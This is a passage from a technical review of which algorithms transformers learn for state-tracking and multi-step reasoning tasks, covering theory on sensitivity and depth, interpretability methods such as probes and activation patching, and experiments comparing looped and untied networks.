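Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, measure a function's average sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped on its own, averaged over all inputs. Average sensitivity is n for the parity of all n bits, because every flip changes the output, about √n for a majority vote, and 1 for a function that returns the first bit. They prove that if a transformer computes a function whose sensitivity grows in proportion to n, even tiny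 random changes to its weights will substantially change its outputs on long enough inputs. A transformer that computes parity therefore sits at a sharp, isolated minimum of the loss, which they argue is hard for training to find. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites later work that also links lower sensitivity to flatter minima, for functions with more than two possible outputs.

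The theorem applies to bidirectional attention in the limit of long inputs, and it describes the loss around a solution, not the path that training takes. The idea carries over to the triangle, since changing any one element of a product in a group always changes the result, which makes the word problem as sensitive as a function can be. But this sensitivity is a property of the task, so it is no reason to expect a scan rather than a sequential algorithm.

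*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) defines a task's globality degree as the smallest number of input tokens that a network must consider together, along with a count of how often each token occurs, to get any information about the answer. In the paper's cycle task, the input lists the links of either one ring of 2n points or two rings of n points, and the network must decide whether two given points are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the network must combine at least n. A network with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training iterations once n reached 7.

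Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They prove only that training fails on a variant with one ring or three, for transformers with attention in both directions and random position vectors. This barrier isn't specific to sequential algorithms, since the networks also failed to learn the cycle task's parallel solution, which uses the doubling trick for following links.

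For D3, however, the number of reflections is informative by itself. If it is even, the product is a rotation, which leaves three candidates and raises the accuracy of a guess to 33.3 per cent, compared with only 18.0 per cent from six half-reliable products. An attention head that weights all positions equally already provides this count, and the theoretical networks in Kim and Suzuki and in Wen and colleagues both start with such attention. The network would still have to learn which counts are odd, but a sequence of six elements has only seven possible counts. It could therefore learn to use the count of reflections, which is the basis of the two-stage shortcut, before it has learned a single product. A5 offers no similar first step because it doesn't break down into counters.

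### Short paths through residual connections

Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, information can pass through a layer's computation or skip it. A network with n layers therefore has 2ⁿ paths from input to output. With five layers, only one of the 32 paths goes through every layer. In the sequential algorithm for six elements, the first two elements affect the answer through that one path.

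Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied these paths in networks that classify images. Their main network had 110 layers in 54 blocks, and over 95 per cent of its paths went through 19 to 35 blocks. They sampled paths of each length in the trained network and measured how much gradient reached the input. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. When they multiplied the gradient at each length by the number of paths of that length, they found that most of the total came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep.

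They also deleted blocks from the trained network. Removing any one block made little difference, except for the few that reduce the image's resolution, where the effect was modest. Removing a layer from a network without skip connections reduced its accuracy to chance. A transformer that computes one product per layer should also fail this test, because removing any layer would leave out a product.

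*On residual network depth* (2025) still describes the gradients in residual networks as coming mainly from relatively short paths. It also reports that a much shallower but wider residual network outperformed a very deep, thin one. The wider network's designers attributed this to "diminishing feature reuse" in the deeper network's extra layers.

It is doubtful how far this applies to transformers on step-by-step tasks. Recognising an image may not require many dependent steps, in which case the network loses little by relying on short paths. There is also little reason to expect trouble with short chains. Veit and colleagues found that the gradient became negligible only on paths of more than about 20 blocks, and a chain of six elements needs five. By this argument, training would struggle with a chain of several dozen steps at one step per layer, but not with a parallel scan of the same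 chain, which needs only about six layers.

### Memorising first and finding the rule later

Sometimes a network first memorises its training examples, answering them correctly but doing no better than chance on new ones. Long after its training accuracy has become perfect, its accuracy on new examples rises too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking, and it often occurs on tasks such as modular arithmetic.

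Whether a network gets past the first stage depends partly on how much of the task the training data cover. If training uses 1,000 of the 46,656 sequences of six elements, the network can fit the training data by storing 1,000 answers, and its accuracy on the other sequences stays at one in six. A larger training set means more answers to store, but the multiplication table still has 36 entries. At some point, a rule should therefore take less capacity than the stored answers. But if training uses all 46,656 sequences, no new examples remain to test whether the network has learned a rule or a lookup table. The mix of one-step and composed examples may matter as much as the total number.

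Storing many answers can take a surprisingly small network. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could memorise a given number of random facts, from 45 to 49,920. The width it needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. At a fixed width, adding layers increased capacity less than proportionally. All 46,656 answers in the triangle task would fall within the range they tested, but the comparison is loose for two reasons. Each of their facts had only two input tokens, and their vocabulary grew with the number of facts, which gave the network more token vectors in which to store information. The triangle task has only six symbols. When the facts contained regularities, such as a relation that follows from two others, the networks used them to fit more facts into the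 same size.

More data doesn't always help a network find the rule. When Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer network on hidden parity with 20 bits, it succeeded with 50,000 repeated examples but failed with a million. In the successful run, the loss stayed on a plateau while attention gradually concentrated on fewer positions, then dropped to zero. In the failed run, attention never concentrated. The successful run wasn't grokking in the strict sense, because the training loss didn't fall until the breakthrough. The results still suggest that a network can get too many different examples as well as too few, at least when the signal from each is weak.

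Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss. A stored answer for one sequence helps with only that sequence, while an entry in the multiplication table for the first product helps with 1,296 of the 46,656 sequences. Weight decay should therefore remove a lookup table but keep a rule, which is a common explanation for the second stage of grokking. Weight decay favours a scan as much as a sequential algorithm, and slightly more in an untied network, where the scan needs fewer copies. However, Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer needs either larger weights or more extreme rescaling between layers to compute parity as the input gets longer, so strong weight decay could work against any correct solution on long inputs.

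The size of the initial weights may also matter, depending on the training method. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied that size in image classifiers. With plain stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate, every network fitted more than 99.5 per cent of its training images, but accuracy on new images fell from 85.0 per cent with the smallest initial weights to 58.6 per cent with the largest. Extending training to 5,000 passes didn't close the gap. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the gap was 4.3 points. Plain gradient descent with a higher learning rate and strong weight decay reduced it to 0.3 points.

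Transformer training normally uses Adam or a similar optimizer, so these results suggest that the initial scale should have only a small effect. But Das and colleagues didn't test transformers, and they measured accuracy, not how the networks got their answers. Two networks with the same accuracy on the triangle task could have learned different algorithms.

### Which pressures single out sequential algorithms

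The weak signal doesn't support the stronger claim that gradient training disfavours sequential algorithms as such, because multiplying six elements takes five products however they are bracketed. The results on sensitivity and globality don't support it either, because they concern the task rather than the algorithm.

These results do favour memorisation on short chains. Abbe and colleagues exclude tasks in which some input occurs so often that a network could beat chance by memorising its answer. With 46,656 possible inputs and many passes through the data, a network can get around the barrier by storing answers.

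*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach and Yehudai, 2021) proves more generally that gradient descent can teach a deep network a function only if a shallow network can at least weakly approximate it. So for any task a deep network can learn this way, some shallow solution does at least slightly better than chance, and training may well find it first. This is a reason to expect training to favour shallow solutions over deep ones, including a deep scan.

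The short-path argument separates the two methods mainly on long chains. For six elements, the difference between three layers and five is probably too small to decide the outcome.

The argument from copies is the most specific to sequential algorithms, but it applies only when the layers have separate weights. The bias can't come from gradient descent alone, because recurrent networks also learn by gradient descent, and those in Liu and colleagues' experiments learned to update a state one step at a time without difficulty when every state was a target. Looping removes the need for copies, but it doesn't strengthen the signal from the final answer. In Kim and Suzuki's experiment, the network that learned nothing from final answers used one layer's weights at every step, although it still had to learn separately which values to combine at each step.

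## Which algorithms ordinary transformers learn

Researchers find out which method a trained transformer uses by looking inside the network or testing it on inputs where the methods would give different answers. The standard untied transformers studied this way were mostly small ones trained on artificial tasks. Some had learned a scan or something close to it, and others had learned rules that work only on certain inputs. In one experiment, a network spread its steps over successive layers.

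### How to look inside

The simplest tool is the linear probe. Researchers train a separate probe for each layer and test it on new inputs. They keep the probes simple because a more powerful one could take r1 and s0 from the vectors and multiply them itself, so its success wouldn't show that the network had computed the product.

A transformer's last step turns the final layer's vector into a score, or logit, for each possible output token. The logit lens applies that same step to an earlier layer's vector, so it needs no extra training. This shows how early the answer appears in a form the last step can decode, but it can miss a state that a layer stores in some other form.

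Both tools show only that a state is readable, and the network may not use it. Suppose a network runs a scan on eight elements and outputs every running product. After layer 2, the third position holds the product of the first three elements, and a probe will find it there. But the eighth position gets its answer by multiplying the product of the first four elements by the product of the last four, so changing the third position's vector after layer 2 would not change that answer.

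A probe can also fail to detect information that is present in a layer. Li and colleagues trained networks to combine permutations, and in some of them a linear probe could read the final permutation from the last layer but not whether it was even or odd, although the permutation determines this.

Activation patching tests whether the network uses a vector. The researcher runs the network on a clean input and on a corrupted one with a different answer, then repeats the corrupted run with some vectors copied in from the clean run. If the output moves towards the clean answer, those vectors matter. Li and colleagues measure the movement with a normalised logit difference:

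(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. If this difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching, the score is 6/8 = 0.75, so the patch has restored most of the clean behaviour.

Ablation removes information instead, either by setting a vector to zero or by replacing it with one from another input. Zeros can put the network in a state that never occurred in training, so the drop in performance may exaggerate how much the vector matters. Causal scrubbing is a stricter version in which the researcher chooses the replacement to test a proposed explanation. If the explanation is right, the original vector and its replacement should carry the same information, and performance should hardly change.

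Attention weights alone are a poor guide to which information a network uses. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) found layers in which a token attended strongly to all other tokens but one, and the information the network used came from that one.

### Signatures of four algorithms

Li and colleagues worked out what probes and patching should show for four algorithms: the sequential algorithm, the associative scan, any constant-depth method (such as the two-stage method for D3), and one they call the parity-associative algorithm. The parity-associative algorithm first finds whether the product is an even or odd permutation, then uses a scan to work out the rest. A permutation is even if an even number of swaps produces it. In D3 the odd permutations are the reflections, so finding the parity means counting reflections.

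The table gives the number of running products of a sequence of eight D3 elements that a probe should be able to read after each layer. The numbers are based on the assumption that the parity-associative algorithm uses its first layer to compute parity.

| | Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Associative scan | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
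| Two-stage method | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Parity-associative | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Parity only, in the last two methods | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In the patching experiment, Li and colleagues change the first element, then restore the clean vectors at the first few positions after a given layer. With the sequential algorithm, the first element's influence moves one position further per layer, so restoring the first four positions is enough after layer 3. With the scan, the influence has reached the eighth position by that layer, so the first eight need restoring. For both algorithms, the minimum number of positions to restore matches the number in the table.

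The parity-associative algorithm produces two patterns. If the changed element has the same parity as the original, the stretch doubles with each layer, as in a scan. If the parity differs, the wrong parity spreads to every position early on, so restoring a short stretch corrects the rest of the answer but not its parity.

The sequential signature assumes that the state passes from position to position. If a network first gathered all the elements at the last position and then updated the state there, a probe would still show the steady growth, but the patching results would look more like those of a constant-depth method. Li and colleagues describe their signatures as necessary but not sufficient evidence for an algorithm.

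When people report that a transformer "took a shortcut", they can mean quite different things. The network may have learned a scan, which is an exact method. It may have learned a heuristic, a rule that relies on some feature of the training examples and fails without it. Or it may have memorised answers. A single test rarely distinguishes all three, because patching can provide evidence of a scan, inputs without the feature can expose a heuristic, and new inputs can expose memorisation.

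### Shallow networks on long sequences

In 2022, Liu and colleagues tested whether training produces the kind of shortcut their theorems describe. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 semiautomata, including gridworlds and the non-solvable groups A5 and S5. The networks had to output the semiautomaton's state after each of 100 inputs. On every task, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on new sequences drawn the same way as the training data. Groups in which the order of inputs matters needed deeper networks.

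The networks can't memorise whole inputs of this length. Nor can they compute one state per layer, since a 16-layer network would have to merge more than six steps in each layer to process 100 inputs. High accuracy therefore shows that training found some parallel method, but not which one. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the networks match their constructions. They found some attention heads that spread their weight evenly, as a counter would, but they could interpret only a few simple networks. Results also varied a lot between runs.

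The failures give better evidence about the method. A network that computes parity by counting the 1s should fail on counts it rarely saw in training. Each training input was a 1 with probability one half, so only about one full-length sequence in 60,000 had 1s in more than 70 positions. When Liu and colleagues changed that probability, accuracy fell and was lowest on the unfamiliar counts. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, stayed perfectly accurate. A network that updated the parity one input at a time, or combined neighbouring flips in a scan, would not need the total count, so the errors suggest that the transformer was counting.

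The network also failed on sequences longer than those in training, possibly because it hadn't learned to handle position numbers absent from training. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by randomly shifting the positions during training, so that training included every position the network would need. Accuracy on long sequences improved but didn't become perfect, and removing the position information altogether had a similar effect.

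The LSTMs also needed fewer state labels. On S5, the transformers could fail when the training data included labels for only a small fraction of the states, while the LSTMs did well at every fraction tested. The transformers still reached 99.6 per cent accuracy when the target was only part of the state, such as where the first of the five objects ended up. Transformers could learn the parallel solutions in many settings, but these solutions depended more than the recurrent ones on the training data covering the right cases.

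### Two ways to track a permutation

Li and colleagues used the signatures to identify which method a model had learned. In most experiments, they trained Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model pretrained on text, to output the running products of 100 permutations from either S3 or S5. They also tried GPT-2 and other sizes of Pythia, with and without pretraining.

The trained models fell into two broad groups. In one group, the results matched an associative scan. The stretch of positions that mattered grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer, and so did the share of running products that a probe could read. Setting a single position's vector to zero greatly hurt performance at almost any position in the early layers, but in later layers the positions where it did so were further apart. The strongest attention links formed a rough tree, although some were redundant or crossed.

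The second group matched the parity-associative algorithm. Probes could read the parity from an early layer. On S3, the probes at that stage gave the correct state a probability of about one in three, as expected if only the parity is known. These models also had attention heads that attended more to odd permutations. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave clearly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. The highest score was 90.1 per cent in an S3 model of this type and 3.3 per cent in a model that had learned a scan.

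Models in the second group also learned the parity of all 100 running products before the products themselves, whereas the scan models improved on both together. This fits the argument that counting reflections is useful in D3 before the network can multiply anything. S5 also has a parity, so models could learn it first there too.

All the models were nearly perfect up to some length, usually close to the 100 elements used in training, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. The scan models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. They stopped getting the parity and the exact state right at the same length, while the parity-associative models still got the parity right on sequences where they no longer got the state right. Li and colleagues suspect that the parity-associative models compute the rest of the state by a brittle method, perhaps based on heuristics or memorisation. So their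 mechanism combines an exact count, a scan, and possibly some stored answers.

Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. They also didn't find a fully constant-depth solution, although one exists for S3, so training doesn't necessarily produce the shallowest correct method. The order of the training data alone could determine which of the two mechanisms a model learned.

The result about step-by-step simulation is weaker than it sounds, because none of these models had enough layers to track 100 permutations one at a time. A 12-layer model that computes one product per layer can combine at most 13 elements, and even the largest GPT-2 has only 48 layers. The 12-layer model could have computed the first 13 running products this way, but a network that needs a scan for the later positions would gain little from learning a separate method for the early ones. The experiment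 shows what models learn when the sequential algorithm doesn't fit in their layers, but not which algorithm they would learn on a chain short enough for both.

### Counting minus signs

Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, did use chains that fitted. LEGO stands for Learning Equality and Group Operations. Each input is a shuffled list of clauses such as

a = +1; d = −c; b = −a; c = +b

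and the network must give the value of every variable. Working through the chain gives a = +1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = +1. The variables' values are the states, and *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) accordingly treats LEGO as a form of state tracking.

A model can find the value of d without working through the chain. The last variable is the only one that appears just once, and the same parity count gives its value, which is +1 if the total number of minus signs is even and −1 if it is odd. Here there are two minus signs, so d is +1.

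Zhang, Backurs and colleagues trained BERT, a 12-layer transformer with separate weights in each layer and attention in both directions, on chains of 12 variables. Starting from random weights, the network learned the last variable before almost all the others. They suggest that it was counting minus signs, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from the order of learning, not from patching. Later in training, accuracy on the last variable fell before rising together with the rest, which suggests that the network replaced counting with a method that worked on every variable.

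Counting minus signs gives the exact answer on these inputs, but only because of their format. If the input is a = +1; b = −a; b = −a, the repeated clause makes the number of minus signs even, so the count gives +1, but b is −1. Chains that branch cause the same problem. Networks trained on the first five variables and the last one did worse on the variables in between than networks trained on the first five alone, even though they had strictly more information. What they learned about the last variable seems to have interfered.

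BERT models pretrained on text didn't show this early rise in accuracy on the last variable, and they did better on longer chains. Their advantage seems to come from attention patterns rather than knowledge of language. Some of their heads already linked identical tokens and others linked neighbouring ones, and LEGO requires both operations. Training a random network's heads to attend in these patterns, on meaningless data, reproduced much of the benefit.

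Probes suggest that the BERT networks that solved the whole chain didn't strictly resolve one variable per layer. In ALBERT, a looped version of BERT, the number of resolved variables grew more evenly with depth. After training on the first six variables, BERT was only somewhat better than chance on the seventh, while ALBERT was nearly perfect on the seventh and eighth and better than chance on the ninth. Randomly varying ALBERT's number of loops during training helped it generalize to variables even later in the chain.

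The depth the networks needed also grew more slowly than the length of the chain, whereas computing one variable per layer would take as many layers as variables. These results rule out a strictly sequential algorithm in the shallower networks. For the 12-layer BERT, which had enough layers to compute one variable in each, the probes are only suggestive, because nobody tested whether later layers used the values readable at each layer.

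Zhang, Backurs and colleagues also tried D3, where counting minus signs no longer works. Untied transformers still did not reliably learn the step-by-step method. Networks with random initial weights struggled to fit even the training examples, and no network followed the chain more than one variable past those it had trained on.

### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

LEGO can also be seen as following links through a graph (*Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, 2026). An ordinary transformer did learn to take one step per layer on another task of this kind. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained an untied six-layer transformer on binary trees with 16 nodes (*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, 2024). The input lists a tree's links in random order, followed by a goal and the root,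 and the network must output the path from the root to the goal. It has to choose the first branch in a single pass, before writing any of the path. It got 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees right.

The network works backwards from the goal. In layer 1, attention brings the two ends of each link together at one position and copies the goal to the last position. In layer 2, attention from the last position picks out the link that leads to the goal and copies the goal's parent. Layer 3 does the same for the parent's parent, and so on. Six layers can therefore climb five links.

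Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with causal scrubbing. If layer 4 fetches the node three links above the goal, its attention output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there. They swapped these outputs, did the same for the other layers, and found that the network kept close to 100 per cent of its performance on paths of up to five links. This is much stronger evidence than finding that successive states become readable in successive layers, because it tests what each layer contributes to the answer.

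For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It does this at positions whose own tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, and its last layers join the resulting pieces of path. Replacing the vectors at these positions had no effect on paths of up to four links, a minimal effect at five and a large effect beyond that. In difficult cases, the network falls back on a heuristic. It raises the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own, although such a child may still lead to the wrong branch.

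One network therefore combined a sequential algorithm, a parallel extension and a heuristic. Calling it either sequential or parallel would be misleading, because the balance depended on how far away the goal was.

Several features of the task may have made the sequential part easier to learn. Each step looks up a link in the input, so the layers don't need their own copies of a multiplication table. Every node has only one parent, so climbing involves no choice. The model is trained to predict the whole path, including predictions close to the goal that need only a step or two, and these should strengthen the training signal for a single step. Brinkmann and colleagues didn't test which of these features matters. They analysed only one network, with one attention head per layer, and only on inputs that listed the links from the leaves upwards.

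### Searching from every point at once

Saparov and colleagues also trained a six-layer untied transformer to follow links, but it learned a different method. Their graphs could branch and rejoin, and the network had to output the next point on a route from a start to a goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps the network must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

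They then traced the computation for individual inputs by changing one attention weight at a time and observing how the output changed. The results suggest that the network keeps, for each point in the graph, a set of points reachable from it. Each layer appears to extend all of these sets at once, using the doubling trick for following links.

Whether it learned this depended on the training graphs. Random graphs rarely require a long search, and a network trained on them did poorly even at a lookahead of five. Saparov and colleagues then generated graphs with equal numbers of examples at each lookahead, designed to make simple heuristics useless, and networks trained on these were nearly perfectly accurate. A network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 also solved graphs with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but nothing longer. On larger graphs, training became less reliable, and adding parameters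 didn't help.

Depth probably contributes to the contrast with the tree network. A network with six layers could climb far enough to solve many of the 16-node trees one link at a time, but it couldn't search 12 steps ahead that way from a single starting point. Other differences may also contribute, because the search network could attend to later tokens, was trained on a single next point instead of a whole path, and saw hundreds of millions of examples.

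Results for an even shallower network fit this pattern. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) trained a three-layer transformer to follow a chain of facts. Its accuracy was 100 per cent on three steps, 46.1 per cent on four and 25.1 per cent on five. The paper's theory predicts that three layers can always manage three steps, can manage four only if the facts come in a suitable order, and fail at five. If the first layer has to join the two halves of each fact, as it did in the tree network, only two layers remain for following the chain. At one step per layer, the network could then follow only two steps, so its success at three suggests that it merged some steps.

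A heuristic can also prevent a network from learning to search at all. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* uses star-shaped graphs in which several arms lead out from a start point, and the network must output the arm that ends at a given target. During training, the network receives the correct previous point at each step, so it can find almost every next point by looking up a single link. Only choosing the arm requires a search. In the standard set-up, networks learned the lookup but chose the right arm no more often than chance.

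### Learning digits from the wrong end

Adding numbers by hand is a sequential algorithm. It starts with the units and carries to the left, so each digit depends on the carry from the digit to its right. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer transformers on sums of four numbers, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740, and recorded when each digit of the answer became accurate during training.

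The networks learned the thousands digit first and the units last. They did so even when trained to write the answer backwards, as 0471, which should favour starting with the units. Their predicted totals were only roughly right at first, with errors that followed a bell curve, which narrowed as training continued.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this order to correlations in the training data, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. A large first digit in any of the four numbers makes a large total more likely, so the network can improve its guess at the thousands digit by using one number at a time. It can't do this for the units digit, because if the digits are random, knowing three of the four units digits gives no information about the last digit of the sum.

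When multiplying by a single digit, the networks learned the digits in a different order, starting from both ends at once. The units digit became accurate early, which also makes sense, because the last digit of 345,901 × 8 depends only on the 1 and the 8.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. The network failed to learn the lower digits, and after 400,000 training steps most of its error rates were still around 90 per cent, no better than guessing. The answers were written backwards, so the thousands digit came last and the network couldn't have used it to work out the others. Learning to predict it must have helped in some other way, perhaps by building internal vectors that the network also uses to predict the lower digits.

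These results show the order in which a network learns the digits, which can differ from the order in which it computes them. A network could learn the thousands digit first and still end up with layers that carry from right to left. Ruling this out would require probing and patching the trained network. The experiments do show that the network didn't learn the digits in the order of the schoolbook method, with each digit building on the one before.

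### What held-out inputs can rule out

None of these studies found a network that had simply memorised answers to whole inputs, but few of them gave it the chance. The number of possible inputs was far larger than the number of training examples:

| Experiment | Training examples | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, parity | up to 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Li and colleagues, S3 | 900,000 | about 6.5 × 10⁷⁷ |
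| Zhang, Backurs and colleagues, 12 variables | 120,000 | well over a billion |
| Zhao and colleagues, addition | 1,000,000 | 10¹² |

A network that does well on new inputs under these conditions can't be using a complete lookup table. We therefore can't infer from these experiments how often training would produce such a table for a six-element chain in D3, where storing every answer is feasible.

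High accuracy on held-out sequences wouldn't show that a network works step by step on short chains either. A network with only two layers could store the products of all 216 sequences of three elements, look up each half of a six-element input, and multiply the two results. Once every triple had appeared in training, it would answer any new six-element sequence correctly, mostly from memory. Only an intervention on the intermediate layers could distinguish this network from one that computes five products in turn.

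## Architectural constraints that encourage one step per layer

On chains of plus and minus signs, ALBERT, which reuses one set of weights in every layer, resolved the variables at a more even pace than BERT, whose layers have separate weights. This fits the argument from copies. Several later experiments, most from 2026, test whether sharing weights also changes the algorithm a network learns.

### The Universal Transformer

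*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) introduced looping to transformers. Transformers often failed to copy strings longer than those in training, which recurrent networks did easily. Dehghani and colleagues suspected that the cause was the fixed stack of separate layers, which doesn't encourage a network to learn an operation it can repeat. Their model applies one block repeatedly to all positions at once. Before each repetition, it adds a vector that indicates how many times the block has run. In one version, a position can stop early once a learned halting score is high enough.

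The bAbI benchmark has 20 kinds of questions about short stories, some of which require combining two or three facts. With 10,000 training examples per task, the standard transformer had an average error of 15.2 per cent and failed ten tasks. The Universal Transformer had an average error of 0.23 per cent and failed none, although these figures come from the best of ten runs. With halting, it applied its layer to each position an average of 2.3 times when the question needed one fact, 3.1 times for two facts and 3.8 times for three.

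A network with halting doesn't always use more loops on longer chains, despite what those averages suggest. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) trained a Universal Transformer, with halting, to decide whether one point in a graph can be reached from another. The number of loops it used barely grew with the number of links it had to follow, and it did no better than chance at eight or more links.

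### Facts that only some layers hold

*The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) gives an early version of the argument that a transformer whose layers don't share weights needs a separate copy of an operation in each layer that might use it. Such a transformer learns successive operations in successive layers. If the training data shows the operations in only some orders, each layer learns only some of them, and the network can't recombine them freely.

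*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with facts stored in the weights. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a transformer retrieves John Lennon in its early layers and Yoko Ono in later ones. If only the early layers store the fact about Lennon's spouse, the second step fails.

Researchers trained small networks on 40,000 invented facts and about 274,000 two-step questions. Five per cent of the facts appeared in training only on their own, and each test question combined two of these. An ordinary four-layer transformer failed completely, as did an eight-layer one, however long it trained. A four-layer block applied twice, which has the same effective depth as the eight-layer network, learned to answer the test questions after about 7,000 passes through the data. When the block was applied four times, it needed about 2,000 passes.

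The logit lens shows that, on the test questions, the eight-layer network found the intermediate entity but not the final answer. Kohli and colleagues explain that training did not push its later layers to store facts that the network had only used on their own. The looped network reuses the same weights, so a fact stored for the first step is also available for the second.

This is the most direct evidence for the argument from copies, because the untied network failed exactly where it needed another copy. The experiment shows that looping lets a network reuse what it has learned. But a chain of two lookups has no useful parallel version, so the experiment can't show whether a network would learn a sequential algorithm when a parallel one was also available.

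### Following a cycle

Sesodia and colleagues used a task that offers more of a choice. Each prompt lists the links of a cycle through 16 nodes in random order, then gives a start node and a number of hops from 1 to 15. If the links lead from 3 to 11, then to 6, 2 and 9, four hops from node 3 end at node 9. Because the links are in the prompt, the network has to learn how to look one up but doesn't need a multiplication table. Training started with single hops and gradually moved on to longer walks.

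The main comparison is between a four-layer block applied eight times and an untied stack of 32 layers. A run solves the task if it is at least 80 per cent accurate at every number of hops. Success depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights:

| Peak learning rate | Looped, 4 layers × 8 | Untied, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 |
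| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.001, with extra losses on middle layers | not tested | 2 of 5 |

The extra losses applied the usual next-token targets to the outputs of layers 8, 16 and 24, without naming any node on the route.

The difference between the looped and untied networks is large at a learning rate of 0.001 but nearly disappears at 0.0003, where the looped network took an average of 45,000 training steps to reach a solution and the untied one took 55,000. The untied network can therefore learn the task, but over a narrower range of learning rates than the looped one.

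Weight tying may not explain even that difference. The looped network also had vectors identifying each loop, and the output weights of its attention and feed-forward parts started at zero, so the block initially passed its input through unchanged. Kohli and colleagues adopted this zero initialisation because applying shared weights repeatedly can make training unstable. The untied network started from ordinary random weights. Removing the loop vectors made little difference, as three of four runs still solved the task. But Sesodia and colleagues didn't try zero initialisation on the untied network, which might have helped it train at the higher learning rate.

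They also varied how they divided a given depth between layers and loops, always at a learning rate of 0.001. At an effective depth of 32, blocks of two, four and eight layers each solved the task in at least four of five runs, but a 16-layer block applied twice never did. At an effective depth of 16, blocks of two and four layers succeeded in two of five runs, while an eight-layer block applied twice and the untied stack always failed. No network with an effective depth of eight or less succeeded. Eight steps are always enough on a cycle of 16 nodes, because any node more than eight hops ahead is closer going backwards, but a network also needs some layers for other work, such as joining the two ends of each link.

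On a cycle of 32 nodes, a walk of up to 15 hops is the shortest path between its endpoints. At a learning rate of 0.0003, the longest walks solved in the three looped runs were six, zero and one hops, while the longest in each of the three untied runs was one hop. The looped network's advantage on longer chains therefore comes from a single run.

### A staircase and a late burst

To see how the networks reached their answers, Sesodia and colleagues trained linear probes on the vector just before the answer. The table shows the first layer at which a probe could read each node on a four-hop walk. Each row is one run in which the network answered every question correctly.

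| | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, rate 0.001 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Looped, rate 0.0003 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Untied, rate 0.0003 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied with extra losses, rate 0.001 | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

In the looped network, a new node becomes readable every few layers. In the untied network, no node beyond the start is readable for 25 layers, and then all four appear between layers 26 and 30. When the untied network is trained with losses on its middle layers, the nodes also become readable one after another, but at uneven intervals.

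The table doesn't establish that only the looped network works step by step. The looped network takes about one loop, or four layers, per hop. The nodes in the untied network's burst appear in order, one or two layers apart, which is closer to one step per layer. That burst could be a fast sequential walk, or the first 25 layers could have done most of the computation at positions the probes didn't cover, for example by joining links into longer ones. Sesodia and colleagues patched only looped networks, so the untied network's algorithm remains unknown.

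Late readability may also be a general property of untied networks. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) studied the recall of stored facts in untied models with 44 and 88 layers. The facts became readable only after 81 to 99 per cent of the layers, generally later than in looped models of equal depth. Each configuration had only one run. Still, recalling a fact involves no long chain of steps, so this result suggests that lateness alone is weak evidence about which algorithm a model uses.

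### Loops that carry several hops

The looped networks' pace depended on the number of loops available. On eight-hop walks, a two-layer block with 16 loops advanced about one hop per loop in two of three runs and finished by loop 12. A four-layer block with eight loops also averaged one hop per loop, but it needed two loops for the first hop and later completed two hops in a single loop. An eight-layer block with only four loops completed several hops per loop.

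The networks didn't always take the shortest route. At 12 hops, the network with 16 loops went forward through all 12 nodes, although walking four steps backwards would have been quicker. Networks could also succeed without a staircase. In the third run of that design, the network answered 99 per cent of eight-hop questions correctly even though hops 2 to 7 never became readable.

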